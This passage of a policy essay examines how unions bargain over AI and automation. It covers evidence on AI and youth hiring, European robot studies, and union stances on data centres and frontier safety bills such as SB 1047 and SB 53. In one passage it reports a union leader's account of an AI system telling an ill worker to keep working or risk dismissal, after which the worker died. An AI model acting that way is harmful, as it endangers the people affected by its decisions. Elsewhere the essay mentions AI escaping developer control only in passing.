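At 25% growth the firm needs all its staff full-time. A tax on payroll savings then raises nothing, although the firm may be making much more money. Suppose the extra sales bring in $2 million a year after materials and other costs. A 5% stake in that profit would yield $100,000. A union that won half of the profit would get each worker a $10,000 raise. Moving to a 32-hour week would now require 25 more employees at a cost of $1.5 million, so the union would probably do better to ask for higher pay.

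Growth at one firm can also hide job losses elsewhere. If the extra customers came from a competitor, the layoffs may happen there, among workers the first firm's union doesn't represent.

Some of the people who lose out may never have been hired. An employer that stops hiring graduates makes no redundancies for a union to negotiate over. The TUC's evidence cites a King's College London study which found that British companies whose work was highly exposed to AI cut employment by an average of 4.5% and junior positions by 5.8%, while average pay rose by more than £1,300. Some of that increase may reflect having fewer low-paid juniors.

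### Workers without a union

Critics object that bargaining leaves out most of the people who need help. About one American worker in nine has a collective agreement, and someone who has lost a job has no employer to bargain with. A union can gain from layoffs if it negotiates only for the workers who remain. In the example above, the 80 remaining workers could split the whole saving for a raise of $15,000 each.

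Unions' main proposal for covering non-members is sectoral bargaining, which *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* (Sherer and McNicholas, 2026) defines as setting binding standards for all workplaces in a sector. Non-members would get the same minimum terms as members, as they do in much of Europe. The TUC says workers with this protection are more willing to accept new technology. One Swedish trade unionist told it, "We don't fear new technology, we fear old technology". The TUC links this attitude to high AI adoption in the Nordic countries, but those countries also have wealthy, highly digital economies, so sectoral bargaining may explain only a little of that adoption.

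*Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, a paper by Patrick Oakford that the Roosevelt Institute published on November 12, 2026, proposes that the United States start by letting states write their own rules for private-sector bargaining with several employers over AI and related technologies. Federal labour law preempts such rules, so Congress would have to lift the preemption for this kind of bargaining. California could then let a union negotiate AI rules with many of the state's hospitals at once. Limiting the change to AI makes it less likely that hostile states could use it to weaken unions generally, but negotiators would struggle to separate AI from the staffing and pay decisions it affects.

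Industry standard boards require less action by Congress. Workers, employers and government officials sit on them and set or recommend minimum terms for an industry. OnLabor, a labour law blog, gives California's Fast Food Council as an example. A board could require employers to give notice before they introduce scheduling software, including at restaurants where nobody belongs to a union. But workers on a board can't strike to break a deadlock, and another OnLabor article warns that wage boards are no substitute for unions.

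Sectoral bargaining could more than double the share of American workers with a collective agreement, according to the Center for American Progress's *New Modeling Shows Sectoral Bargaining Could Dramatically Expand Union Coverage*. The share is so low, however, that exactly doubling the 2025 figure would still leave more than three quarters of workers without an agreement.

None of this helps people who are already out of work, so unions and their allies also want better unemployment insurance. Only about a quarter of unemployed Americans receive benefits, according to Common Dreams' *AI Is Changing Work*. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends raising payments, extending how long they last and widening eligibility.

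The brief is cautious about a separate programme for people displaced by AI, because officials would have to decide who qualifies. If a law firm replaced its clerks with software and the café downstairs then closed, the programme might help the clerks but not the waiters. Congress would also have to keep renewing it. A similar programme for workers displaced by foreign trade stopped accepting new applications in 2022 after Congress failed to renew it.

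Hertel-Fernandez proposes Solidarity Insurance, which would bring the unemployed into contact with unions. Workers could choose an unemployment fund run by a union or worker centre instead of the state's fund. Their payroll contributions would go to the fund they chose, which would pay benefits, arrange retraining and help them find jobs. Unions in Belgium and several Nordic countries already play a similar role, which has helped them recruit and keep members. For the same reason, employers would probably see the American version as a public subsidy for unions. Hertel-Fernandez reports that at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments on both sides.

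*Strike while AI is hot*, from the British centre-left think tank IPPR, proposes a "worker support levy" to help people who move between jobs or have little power at work. The levy would pay into a digital wallet for each worker, who could spend the money on union membership, training or legal help.

School leavers and graduates who cannot find a first job would get little from most of these schemes. American unemployment insurance normally requires a record of earnings, and a wallet funded through work would hold no money for someone who has never had a job. The TUC's strategy welcomes the British government's plan for a Youth Guarantee, which is meant to help young people into work or training.

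## Does union power change what automation does to workers?

Unions that put bargaining first assume they can influence which tasks an employer automates, who keeps their job and who gets the savings. If they can only delay automation or shift the harm to people outside the union, then taxes, benefits or limits on AI would do more for workers. Little research has tested how much influence unions have over AI's effects. The best evidence comes from studies of industrial robots, and it suggests that unions protect people who already have jobs much better than people looking for their first one.

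### How many jobs AI is displacing

The American labour market shows no sign of mass displacement. Unemployment was 4% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). In Thanksgiving week, 181,000 people filed first-time claims for unemployment benefits. Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reports that this was the lowest number since 1969, though the holiday reduced it a little.

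Direct counts of jobs lost to AI vary widely. Companies cited AI for 101,743 job cuts in the first half of 2026, or 23% of the total, according to a tally of employers' announcements by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, reported in Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%*. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a summer survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. In a workforce of about 160 million, 3% would be nearly 5 million people.

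Neither number is reliable. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the press does not report many small layoffs. The 3% is about 38 respondents, who may not know why their employer dismissed them. Both methods also miss jobs that employers never advertised, which may be where AI has had the most effect.

The strongest evidence that AI affects employment concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations (those whose tasks AI can do or speed up) was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

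Young people's employment fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the others, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. An exposed occupation that started with 100 young workers would now have 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 it would have had if it had grown like the others. Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, so the 19% figure doesn't mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs.

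Unemployment data suggest the same. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment had risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but weren't leaving or losing jobs any faster.

### Why economists disagree about young workers

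Other studies from 2026 found no clear effect. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in summer 2026 with those of earlier summers. The 2026 graduates' unemployment rate was not significantly higher, even counting those who wanted a job but were not actively looking. It also had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees.

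This result is compatible with the payroll study. Graduates who cannot find work as programmers may take jobs in shops instead, which would reduce the number of young programmers without adding to unemployment.

Canadian data are a more serious challenge. Statistics Canada used monthly survey data to compare hiring in the six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily replace, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. If AI were the main reason for weak youth hiring in Canada, the fall should have been larger in those jobs.

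The timing is also disputed. The title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) indicates that the decline may have begun too early for generative AI to have started it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that exposed occupations also differ from others in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic and how easily staff can work remotely. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) mentions a further problem, the effect of a general hiring slowdown. When employers stop hiring for any reason, the youngest age group shrinks first, because its members grow older and nobody replaces them.

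Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer some of these objections. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for interest rates and remote work. The gap was 13% a year earlier, and pandemic over-hiring cannot easily explain why it is still widening. But it shrinks when they control for education, is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and partly reflects trends that predate generative AI. They call their findings early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. AI is probably reducing entry-level hiring in some American occupations, but by less than the 19% suggests.

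Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, says in Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) that AI's small effect on jobs so far has "very little predictive power" for its effect in five, ten or fifteen years. In one scenario he and two colleagues examined, AI keeps 3 million Americans out of work at any given time.

### Robots in countries with strong unions

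*Robots and Unions* (Haapanala, Marx and Parolin, 2022) compares the effects of industrial robots across 27 European countries and the United States from 1998 to 2019. It tracks groups of similar people, such as young workers with little education, rather than individuals. As robots spread, industrial employment among young and less educated workers fell more in countries with strong unions. Industrial workers over 35 and those with degrees gained most from robots in those countries.

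Haapanala and colleagues conclude that unions largely preserved their members' jobs until retirement but kept new workers out. This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a factory has 100 workers, loses five each year, and needs only 80 after installing robots. If the union's contract bars layoffs, the factory can reach 80 by hiring nobody for four years, which leaves 20 fewer openings for young people.

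Suppose automation lets a factory with 100 workers run with 80. If it is unionised, it might agree to cut jobs only by not replacing people who leave. A non-union factory could dismiss 20 people at once and keep replacing those who leave. Both factories end up with 80 workers, so the union changes who bears the loss but not its size. Pacific dockworkers accepted a similar arrangement in 1960, under which the workforce could shrink only as men retired.

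The young people industry didn't hire were not necessarily out of work. In strongly unionised countries, unemployment among less educated people stayed low and steady as robots spread. In weakly unionised countries it fell, but from a higher level. The harm to outsiders was therefore less severe than it appears from the industrial figures alone.

Something other than union strength may explain these differences. Countries with strong unions often have stricter dismissal laws too, which protect existing staff in much the same way. Where unions help run unemployment insurance, high membership doesn't necessarily mean more bargaining power in a factory. Unions also tend to survive in industries sheltered from competition, where jobs would have been safer anyway. With only 28 countries, it is hard to separate these explanations.

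### German regions and works councils

Comparing regions within one country removes some of these problems, because the same national laws apply everywhere. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues used German administrative records. They predicted each region's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. For example, if car makers added 60 robots per 1,000 workers and employed a fifth of a region's workforce, they would contribute 12 robots per 1,000 workers to that region's exposure.

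Robots displaced manufacturing jobs, but new jobs in services fully offset the loss. Young people entering the labour market bore most of the harm, while existing staff had more stable employment. The clearest figure on unions, which Haapanala and colleagues take from this study, is that manufacturing workers exposed to robots were twice as likely to stay with their original employer in more unionised regions.

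The method accounts for the possibility that struggling regions buy more robots, but not for the fact that union strength isn't random. German unions are strong at large exporters, including car makers, which could often afford to retrain people. Some workers at these companies might have kept their jobs even without a union.

Works councils provide a closer test because they operate at individual workplaces. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) combined workers' records with data on when German plants adopted robots. Existing workers were less likely to leave or lose their jobs during automation if the plant had a council. Older workers, who find it hardest to move to a new employer, gained most in pay and employment.

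The councils made less difference when labour was scarce, because employers then had their own reasons to keep staff. This suggests that bargaining rights matter most in a weak labour market, when workers otherwise have the least bargaining power.

Findeisen and colleagues also found that councils did not hinder robot adoption. Plants with councils used higher-quality robots, trained more workers and had faster productivity growth afterwards. This is the best evidence that worker representation can influence how technology is used instead of just delaying it. But well-managed plants may be more likely both to have a council and to introduce robots competently, so councils might not explain all of the difference.

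Belloc, Burdin and Landini, in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023), found a similar pattern in a sample of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. Workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use robots and AI tools for analysing data. It is again unclear which caused which, since employees may organise because their employer is automating.

Unions may also affect pay when no one loses a job to robots, because an employer who could automate a task can offer less to the person doing it. In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) found that exposure to robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs in parts of East Germany with weaker unions. But the region's history and lack of alternative employers could explain part of this effect.

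American evidence on unions in general is less encouraging. In *Do More Powerful Unions Generate Better Pro-Worker Outcomes?*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Palagashvili and Sharfuddin (2025) argue that US unions' pay gains have often reduced investment, productivity and future jobs. The German findings don't refute this, because German works councils have less opportunity to raise one employer's costs above its rivals'. They cannot call strikes and normally leave pay to industry-wide agreements. Giving American unions more power to bargain firm by firm would therefore not necessarily produce the same results as in Germany.

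### AI in unionised workplaces

The closest study of unions and AI itself is *Labor Unions and AI Investment* by Park, Lee and colleagues. It compares changes in AI investment and market value at publicly traded American companies after their workers unionised. It measures AI investment by the staff a company employs to develop AI. Unionised firms invested more cautiously, particularly where employees felt less secure and AI was more likely to disrupt operations. But their AI investments added more to the company's value, especially where labour relations were good.

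Park and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny rather than simple resistance. That is plausible, since a union that asks what a system is for might stop a bad purchase. But workers may also unionise because their company is in trouble, and such companies invest less. The study's main outcome is shareholders' gains, which don't show whether workers kept their jobs or received any of the money.

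*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) suggests that employees with more influence over decisions at work are more likely to use generative AI than others in similarly exposed occupations. It draws on a 2024 European survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, 12% of whom used generative AI at work. The difference was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in an employee's influence raised the chance of using AI by 1.6 percentage points more in occupations one standard deviation above average in exposure than in occupations with average exposure.

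The survey measured individual influence, such as whether managers consulted the employee before setting objectives. This differs from union power, since a senior lawyer can have plenty of influence without a union. The link between exposure and use was not significantly stronger in countries where employees had more influence.

Henseke found that AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to say that technology had removed some of their tasks. But in a further analysis designed to isolate the effect of AI, Henseke found no clear effect on people's tasks. This gap probably arose because workers whose jobs were already changing took up AI sooner. A union could likewise appear to cause or prevent job losses because of where it happened to organise.

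OECD researchers surveyed about 5,300 workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries in early 2022. Workers whose employers consulted them about new technology were more positive about AI's effects on their performance and working conditions. But employers who consult their staff probably treat them better in other ways too. The survey also predates ChatGPT and covered only current employees, so it left out people AI had already displaced.

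The TUC goes further, arguing that AI has yet to deliver the promised productivity gains largely because employers exclude workers from decisions about it. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School told the Harvard Gazette that only about a third of companies' AI experiments succeed, but he puts more weight on faulty data and a lack of training. If the TUC is right, stronger unions would help employers automate more effectively, which could raise pay but also bring forward the displacement that unions fear.

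Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports that about 38% of American union members surveyed said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance. The most common type requires employers to notify workers about such tools. Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism* adds that the industries with many of these provisions are not the ones where workers report the most exposure to surveillance technology. The survey shows that unions can win protections, but not that the protections reach the people who most need them or save any jobs.

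Sweden shows that high union membership does not prevent unemployment from rising in AI-exposed work. Between November 2022 and July 2026, the number of registered unemployed people rose by 45% in white-collar occupations and fell by 6% in blue-collar ones. Social Europe's *Sweden’s White-Collar Workers Now Bear the Brunt of Unemployment* reports that the increase was 10% in moderately exposed white-collar occupations and 47% in the most exposed. These figures come from an analysis by LO, the Swedish union federation, which warns that an economic downturn and higher interest rates coincided with the spread of AI. Without similar data for a comparable country with weak unions, it is unclear whether Swedish unions made the increase smaller.

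In Bagnoli (2026), job losses linked to AI exposure were more closely associated with entry-level work in Europe, but with large, highly exposed occupations in the United States. This pattern is consistent with European protections for existing staff shifting job losses to newcomers. But dismissal laws could have this effect without unions, and the analysis is correlational.

### What robot studies can reveal about office work

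Robots in Germany mainly hurt people entering the labour market, and American payroll data show the same for AI so far. Since a ban on layoffs creates no openings for graduates, unions could also negotiate over recruitment, for example by seeking a minimum number of trainees for every ten experienced staff. Members might have to give up part of a raise to help people who cannot yet vote in the union.

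Other conclusions transfer less well, because office AI differs from robots in several ways.

| | Industrial robots | AI in offices |
|---|---|---|
| How it arrives | The employer buys and installs machines | The employer buys software, or staff start using it themselves |
| Union strength | Often high in European manufacturing | Low in many exposed industries, such as American finance |
| Time to negotiate | Usually months of planning and construction | Possibly none, if an existing product gets a new feature |
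| Where displaced work went | New service jobs in Germany | Unknown |

The last row matters most for policy. In Germany, new service jobs offset the manufacturing jobs lost to robots. AI can do many service tasks, so the office workers it displaces might not have a similarly large sector to move to. If they don't, bargaining at the remaining workplaces would help fewer people, and unemployment benefits and taxes on profits from AI would matter more.

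Even if unions protect existing staff from AI as well as they did from robots, most American office workers do not have a union and would need to gain one first. The robot studies are therefore better evidence for extending worker representation than for relying on the unions that already exist.

### Data that would settle the question

A good test would need records of when each workplace introduced an AI system and which tasks the system took over. Researchers would also need payroll data on everyone who worked there before, including their earnings in their next jobs, and on everyone the employer hired afterwards. Finally, they would need the text of any collective agreement, because a clause that only requires notice should have a different effect from one that bars layoffs.

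The harder problem is finding workplaces that differ in union strength but not in much else. Close recognition votes could help. If a union wins 51 to 49 at one insurer and loses 49 to 51 at another, chance probably decided both results, and the two firms are likely to be otherwise similar. If many such pairs later introduced AI, differences in layoffs, pay and hiring would be good evidence of the unions' effect. Few office workplaces hold such votes, though, and a union that wins one may wait years for a contract.

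California has some of the necessary data. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) uses the state's unemployment insurance claims to follow job losses related to AI. From January 2027, employers must also disclose AI's role in large layoffs. Researchers could link both sources to union contracts to see whether unionised employers dismiss fewer people after adopting AI. But neither source covers graduates who have not been hired, so the state would also have to release payroll records showing the ages of new staff.

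## Are union safety positions about safety or jobs?

The robot studies suggest that unions mainly protect people who already have jobs, so a sceptic may wonder whether a union leader who warns that AI is dangerous is really trying to protect jobs. Knowing the motive helps predict what the union will do if a system becomes safe but still replaces its members. It doesn't settle whether a proposal is good, because a self-interested union can still be right that a machine is dangerous.

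### What members' interests predict

The simplest explanation is that a union's position follows from how AI affects its members. AI can replace them, create jobs for them building data centres, copy their work, or leave them responsible for other people's safety when software makes a mistake. Arthur Wheaton, a labour scholar at Cornell University, told Bomey that many unions support technology that comes with training, but "if it's replacing people, they don't want anything to do with it".

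| Union | What AI does to members | Predicted stance | Actual stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBEW (electricians) | Employs them | Build data centres | Lobbies against moratoriums |
| Iron Workers | Employs them | Build data centres | Lobbies for data centres, but also backed SB 1047 and SB 53 |
| Teamsters | Replaces drivers | Keep a human driver | Wants an operator in every autonomous vehicle |
| International Longshoremen's Association | Replaces dockworkers | Restrict the machines | Has a contract that bans fully automated equipment |
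| United Auto Workers | Replaces factory workers | Protect jobs or share the gains | Wants a 32-hour week without a pay cut |
| SAG-AFTRA | Copies performers' work | Consent and payment | Won both for digital replicas, and backed SB 1047 |
| National Nurses United | Leaves nurses answerable for patients | Let nurses overrule software | Wants this, and a halt to new data centres |
| SEIU | Replaces some staff, leaves care workers answerable for patients | Limit AI at work | Wants federal worker protections, and backed SB 1047 and SB 53 |
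| American Federation of Teachers (AFT) | Leaves teachers answerable for pupils | Limit AI in classrooms | Wants this, and its president wants a pause on dangerous frontier AI |

Every union in the table takes the predicted stance on its own members' work. This is limited evidence for the prediction, because anyone who already knows the stances can choose categories to fit them. Nurses, for example, could just as easily count as workers whom AI replaces. A fairer test would be to have people who know nothing about a union's AI policy predict it from its members' jobs.

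Members' interests also do more to explain whom a union wants to protect than how it tries to protect them. Drivers, dockworkers and car workers all face replacement, but the Teamsters want a person in the cab, the auto workers want a shorter working week, and West Coast dockworkers gave up their work rules in 1960 in exchange for income guarantees.

### Electricians and Teamsters

The electricians are the easiest case, because the IBEW openly defends data centres as a source of work.

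The Teamsters are harder to judge because they argue from safety. A union concerned only with safety could name a crash rate, and a time limit for moving a stranded car, at which it would drop its demand for a human operator. The Teamsters set no such threshold even for robotaxis, despite Waymo's strong crash record. This suggests that jobs matter more to them than safety in that case. On heavy trucks, safety alone could still justify their position.

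### Iron Workers, SEIU and the call for a pause

Members' interests don't explain why the Iron Workers and SEIU backed SB 1047, California's vetoed frontier AI safety bill, since it would have saved few of their jobs, if any. But it would also have done them little harm, because a developer can write a safety plan without cancelling construction projects.

The unions also came late to supporting SB 1047. CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), a transcript of an April hearing, records support from the bill's three sponsors, the founder of an AI start-up and the Future of Life Institute, but from no union. Unions are therefore unlikely to have designed the bill to protect jobs. They may have joined because they shared the sponsors' concerns, or to help political allies who could return the favour. A safety rule that stopped construction would be a harder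 test of the Iron Workers' commitment to safety.

AFT president Randi Weingarten's call for a pause is better evidence of a concern with safety, because it could hurt the companies that fund her union's training academy and the investments behind her members' pensions. She also complains that AI companies show too little regard for workers' economic security. But if jobs were her main aim, she would probably have made job protection a condition for ending the pause, as Senator Bernie Sanders's data centre bill does, and she asked only for safety measures. Her proposed ban on self-improving AI would also not protect teachers whose schools buy existing AI tutors.

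The AFT's branches have more immediate concerns. Leah Van Dassor, who leads the teachers' union in St. Paul, Minnesota, told Sparks that she would welcome AI that made her job faster, provided people still made the "deep decisions". Her branch recently put language on AI in its contract. That is the sort of position one would expect given members' interests, so the AFT can hold a self-interested policy on classrooms and a much less self-interested one on frontier models.

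### Olson on small groups with a lot to lose

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson challenged the assumption that people with a common interest will work together for it. If a campaign succeeds, people who did nothing benefit too, so each person is tempted to leave the effort to others. As Econlib explains, Olson argued that such campaigns can succeed, but only if organisers give people a reason to contribute. Unions have used strike pay, insurance and contracts that make everyone in a workplace pay dues.

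The problem is worse for large groups in which each person has little at stake. Knowledge Problem's *People are People* describes the result as a contest between concentrated benefits and diffuse costs. Suppose that automating several ports would save Americans $1 billion a year but cost 10,000 dockworkers $100,000 each. The average American would gain about $3, which is too little to organise a campaign over, but the dockworkers would strike.

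Olson's later book, *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), warned that economies slow down as such groups accumulate. Econlib's *AI vs the rent seekers* applies this argument to AI. The longshoremen's ban on fully automated equipment is a good example of what worried Olson. But he thought that an organisation representing a large part of society would behave better, because its own members would bear much of the lost growth. The AFL-CIO's acceptance of most workplace AI is consistent with this.

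Frontier safety is the opposite of the ports case, because everyone would gain from preventing a catastrophe. Olson's theory predicts the silence of the Teamsters, the IBEW and several other large unions. The unions that do get involved may also fit the theory. Members already pay dues for the sake of their contracts, so a union's lobbyists can support a safety bill at little extra cost.

The best evidence against Olson would be a union that spent heavily on frontier safety. California's labour federation sponsored the bills on automated dismissals but only joined a list of supporters for SB 1047 and SB 53, which suggests it put much less effort into those two. California's lobbying reports don't show whether it did, because they list the bills an organisation lobbied on but not how much it spent on each.

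### Freeman and Medoff on the two faces of unions

The economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff argued in *What Do Unions Do?* (1984) that unions have two faces. The monopoly face is unions' use of their control over the supply of labour to raise members' pay above the market rate. The voice face is their role in telling managers what is wrong at work. An employee who complains alone risks dismissal, and colleagues share the benefit of any improvement, so without a union many people say nothing or quit. Freeman and Medoff found evidence of both faces, since union members earned more than similar non-union workers and were less likely to leave their jobs.

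A rule that a port must hire a worker for each new crane reflects the monopoly face of unions, because it raises demand for members however safe the crane is. A nurse's right to override a bad staffing estimate from software is an example of the voice face. It lets the nurse act on information the software lacks, and doesn't create an extra job by itself.

Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, gave a much more serious example of worker voice in the April speech that Broadband Breakfast covered. She said an AI system told a worker who reported feeling ill to keep working or risk dismissal, and the worker died. One case can't show how common such failures are. But giving a manager the authority to send a sick worker home would fix the problem without protecting anyone's job from automation.

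Many union demands serve both safety and jobs. The Economic Policy Institute argues that workers need "countervailing power" as employers introduce AI, since managers can ignore warnings from people who have no power. But the power to make a manager fix a dangerous system also lets workers block a safe one. One possible test of a union's motive is whether it drops a demand after the employer fixes the fault. If nurses kept resisting staffing software that had matched expert judgement for several years, it would be much more convincing that they were using their bargaining power to protect jobs.

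Freeman and Medoff's idea of voice is less useful for frontier AI. Teachers know a lot about what chatbots do to pupils' work, but they have no special knowledge of how a model might escape its developers' control. Weingarten's warning relies on AI researchers for its credibility. But a union of researchers at Google DeepMind could report dangers its members had seen firsthand.

### Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists

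In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used an example from the American South to explain why some regulations last. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality.

Unions have previously backed rules to protect jobs while others backed them for the public good. Changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act in 1977 led regulators to require scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even at new power plants that burned cleaner coal. Environmentalists wanted less pollution, while the United Mine Workers wanted to protect the high-sulphur mines where many of its members worked. Plants that had to install scrubbers anyway had less reason to switch to cleaner western coal. A simple limit on emissions could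 have cut pollution more cheaply.

The form of a rule is useful evidence of whether its supporters are seeking safety or jobs. A law that sets a safety standard for trucks lets companies choose how to meet it, while a law that requires a licensed driver in every truck guarantees work for drivers. By this test, the Teamsters seem to be protecting jobs, and they are unusually open about it.

Unions don't fit well as the bootleggers in Yandle's theory, who stand to profit from a regulation they support. The frontier safety bills gave unions little beyond SB 53's three seats on a public computing body. An AI company that already paid for safety work had more to gain, because the law would make its competitors pay too. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly, Anthropic said SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Yandle's theory doesn't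 require anyone to be insincere, and Anthropic could want both safer AI and fairer competition.

The campaign for data centres reverses the usual roles. AI companies have billions of dollars at stake, and construction unions supply the publicly appealing argument about good local jobs.

### The alliance between unions and AI safety groups

AI safety groups have researchers and donors that unions lack, while unions have millions of members and long experience in politics. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, written from the safety side, counts SAG-AFTRA's support as a "major endorsement" from a politically influential union. It also says someone had made a deal to combine the safety groups' wish list with another group's in the bill, so SB 1047 was already a compromise between different aims.

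Unions still play a minor role in these coalitions. Only three of the 56 supporters of SB 53 listed in September 2025 were labour organisations. The labour signatories to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* appear alongside Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign for much stricter limits than most unions have endorsed.

Critics outside the alliance think it will slow useful technology. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the Future of Life Institute, which helped organise the declaration, of "doomerism" that would help China win the AI race.

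Some people who worry about catastrophe have a different objection. They think AI safety should deal only with catastrophic risks because the stakes are highest there. If AI could kill billions of people, a coalition wastes its influence by using it to win better severance pay. Additional demands also create opponents. A senator who would vote for safety tests might reject a bill that also redistributed AI companies' profits.

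Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) take the opposite view in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*. They argue that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the loss of people's dignity and control over their working lives. They also argue that catastrophe could develop gradually, as inequality, weaker education and the concentration of wealth destabilise a society until it can no longer manage a crisis.

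Much of their evidence concerns ordinary economic harm. For example, they cite research that found a 21% drop in online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT's release, which is bad for freelancers but far from catastrophic.

Their better argument, taken from Kulveit and colleagues (2025), is that people's work gives them influence. Governments need workers to pay taxes and run public services, and companies need them to make and sell things. If AI did all this, the people in charge would have less reason to listen to everyone else, and a strike would no longer hurt anyone. Humans could lose control of their institutions without any AI rebelling. But this is an argument for keeping human labour necessary, and two of the remedies Hazra and colleagues recommend, better unemployment insurance and retraining, would not do that by themselves.

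Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, connects jobs and safety more directly. He told reporters that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job". If so, a ban on developing it would serve both causes. His institute also has an interest in linking the two. It launched an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in five states where, it said, people were already feeling AI's economic impact. Safety groups may use worries about jobs to win support for safety, and unions may do the reverse.

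### Where their demands conflict

Unions and AI safety groups would disagree most about an AI system that works well. If a developer proved that its model was reliable and easy to control, safety groups would have little reason to keep opposing it, but a union that fears displacement would have more reason to oppose it, because employers could trust the model with more of the union members' work.

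They also disagree about who should have access to powerful models. Hazra and colleagues want AI researchers to focus on open models, partly to reduce the power of large companies. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can shut down every copy. Open models are therefore hard to reconcile with the demand in SB 1047 and the declaration that humans be able to turn powerful systems off.

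A pause would divide the coalition further. Hazra and colleagues see some logic in slowing AI down but doubt it would work, because development could move elsewhere. A pause would also mean less work for electricians and less profit for other unions to share.

These conflicts matter less for modest laws. Whistleblower protection helps a researcher who reports a dangerous model and fits easily with unions' usual work. Developer liability also appeals to both sides, since it gives companies a reason to be careful and lets injured workers sue them. The alliance is therefore more likely to hold on bills like SB 53 than on a pause.

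### Leaders, members and voters

Union leaders' statements on frontier AI are weak evidence of what members think. The AFL-CIO's 2026 survey had a margin of error of about five percentage points for union members, and Shuler said many respondents felt "scared" or uncertain about AI. But the survey measured support for the federation's principles, which don't cover catastrophic risk. Members could overwhelmingly want a human to decide on dismissals and still oppose a pause in AI development.

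In Britain, a July 2025 Survation poll of 2,605 adults for the TUC found that 50% wanted workers and unions to have an equal say with business over the future of AI, while 17% were opposed. This shows that the TUC's demand is fairly popular with the public, but it doesn't show whether the TUC's 5.5 million members agree with it.

Members have had more chances to vote on AI in their own jobs. British performers voted overwhelmingly to refuse digital scanning, and American dockworkers ratified the contract that restricts automation. Convention votes are less direct, because delegates vote on members' behalf. Arria reports that union leaders who embrace AI have faced resistance from ordinary members.

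Endorsements are an even poorer guide to members' views. In 2024 the Teamsters published an electronic poll in which about 60% of participating members preferred Donald Trump for president and 34% preferred Kamala Harris. The union endorsed neither, while the AFL-CIO backed Harris. Wheaton concludes that there is "no single voice for labor".

The elections of November 2026 don't resolve the question. Most large unions usually support Democrats, who won control of the Senate, but voters had many reasons to choose them. Unions that disagree about data centres often endorse the same candidates, so the electricians' and nurses' unions could both welcome the same victory.

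Ballot measures are more informative because they isolate one issue. Voters approved almost every measure to restrict data centres, a clear defeat for the construction unions' position. But the results don't show how union members voted. An electrician might support data centres in general but vote against one beside her house. Unions could ask members directly about the trade-offs, for example whether they would support a pause on frontier AI if it meant less construction work or lower pension fund returns.
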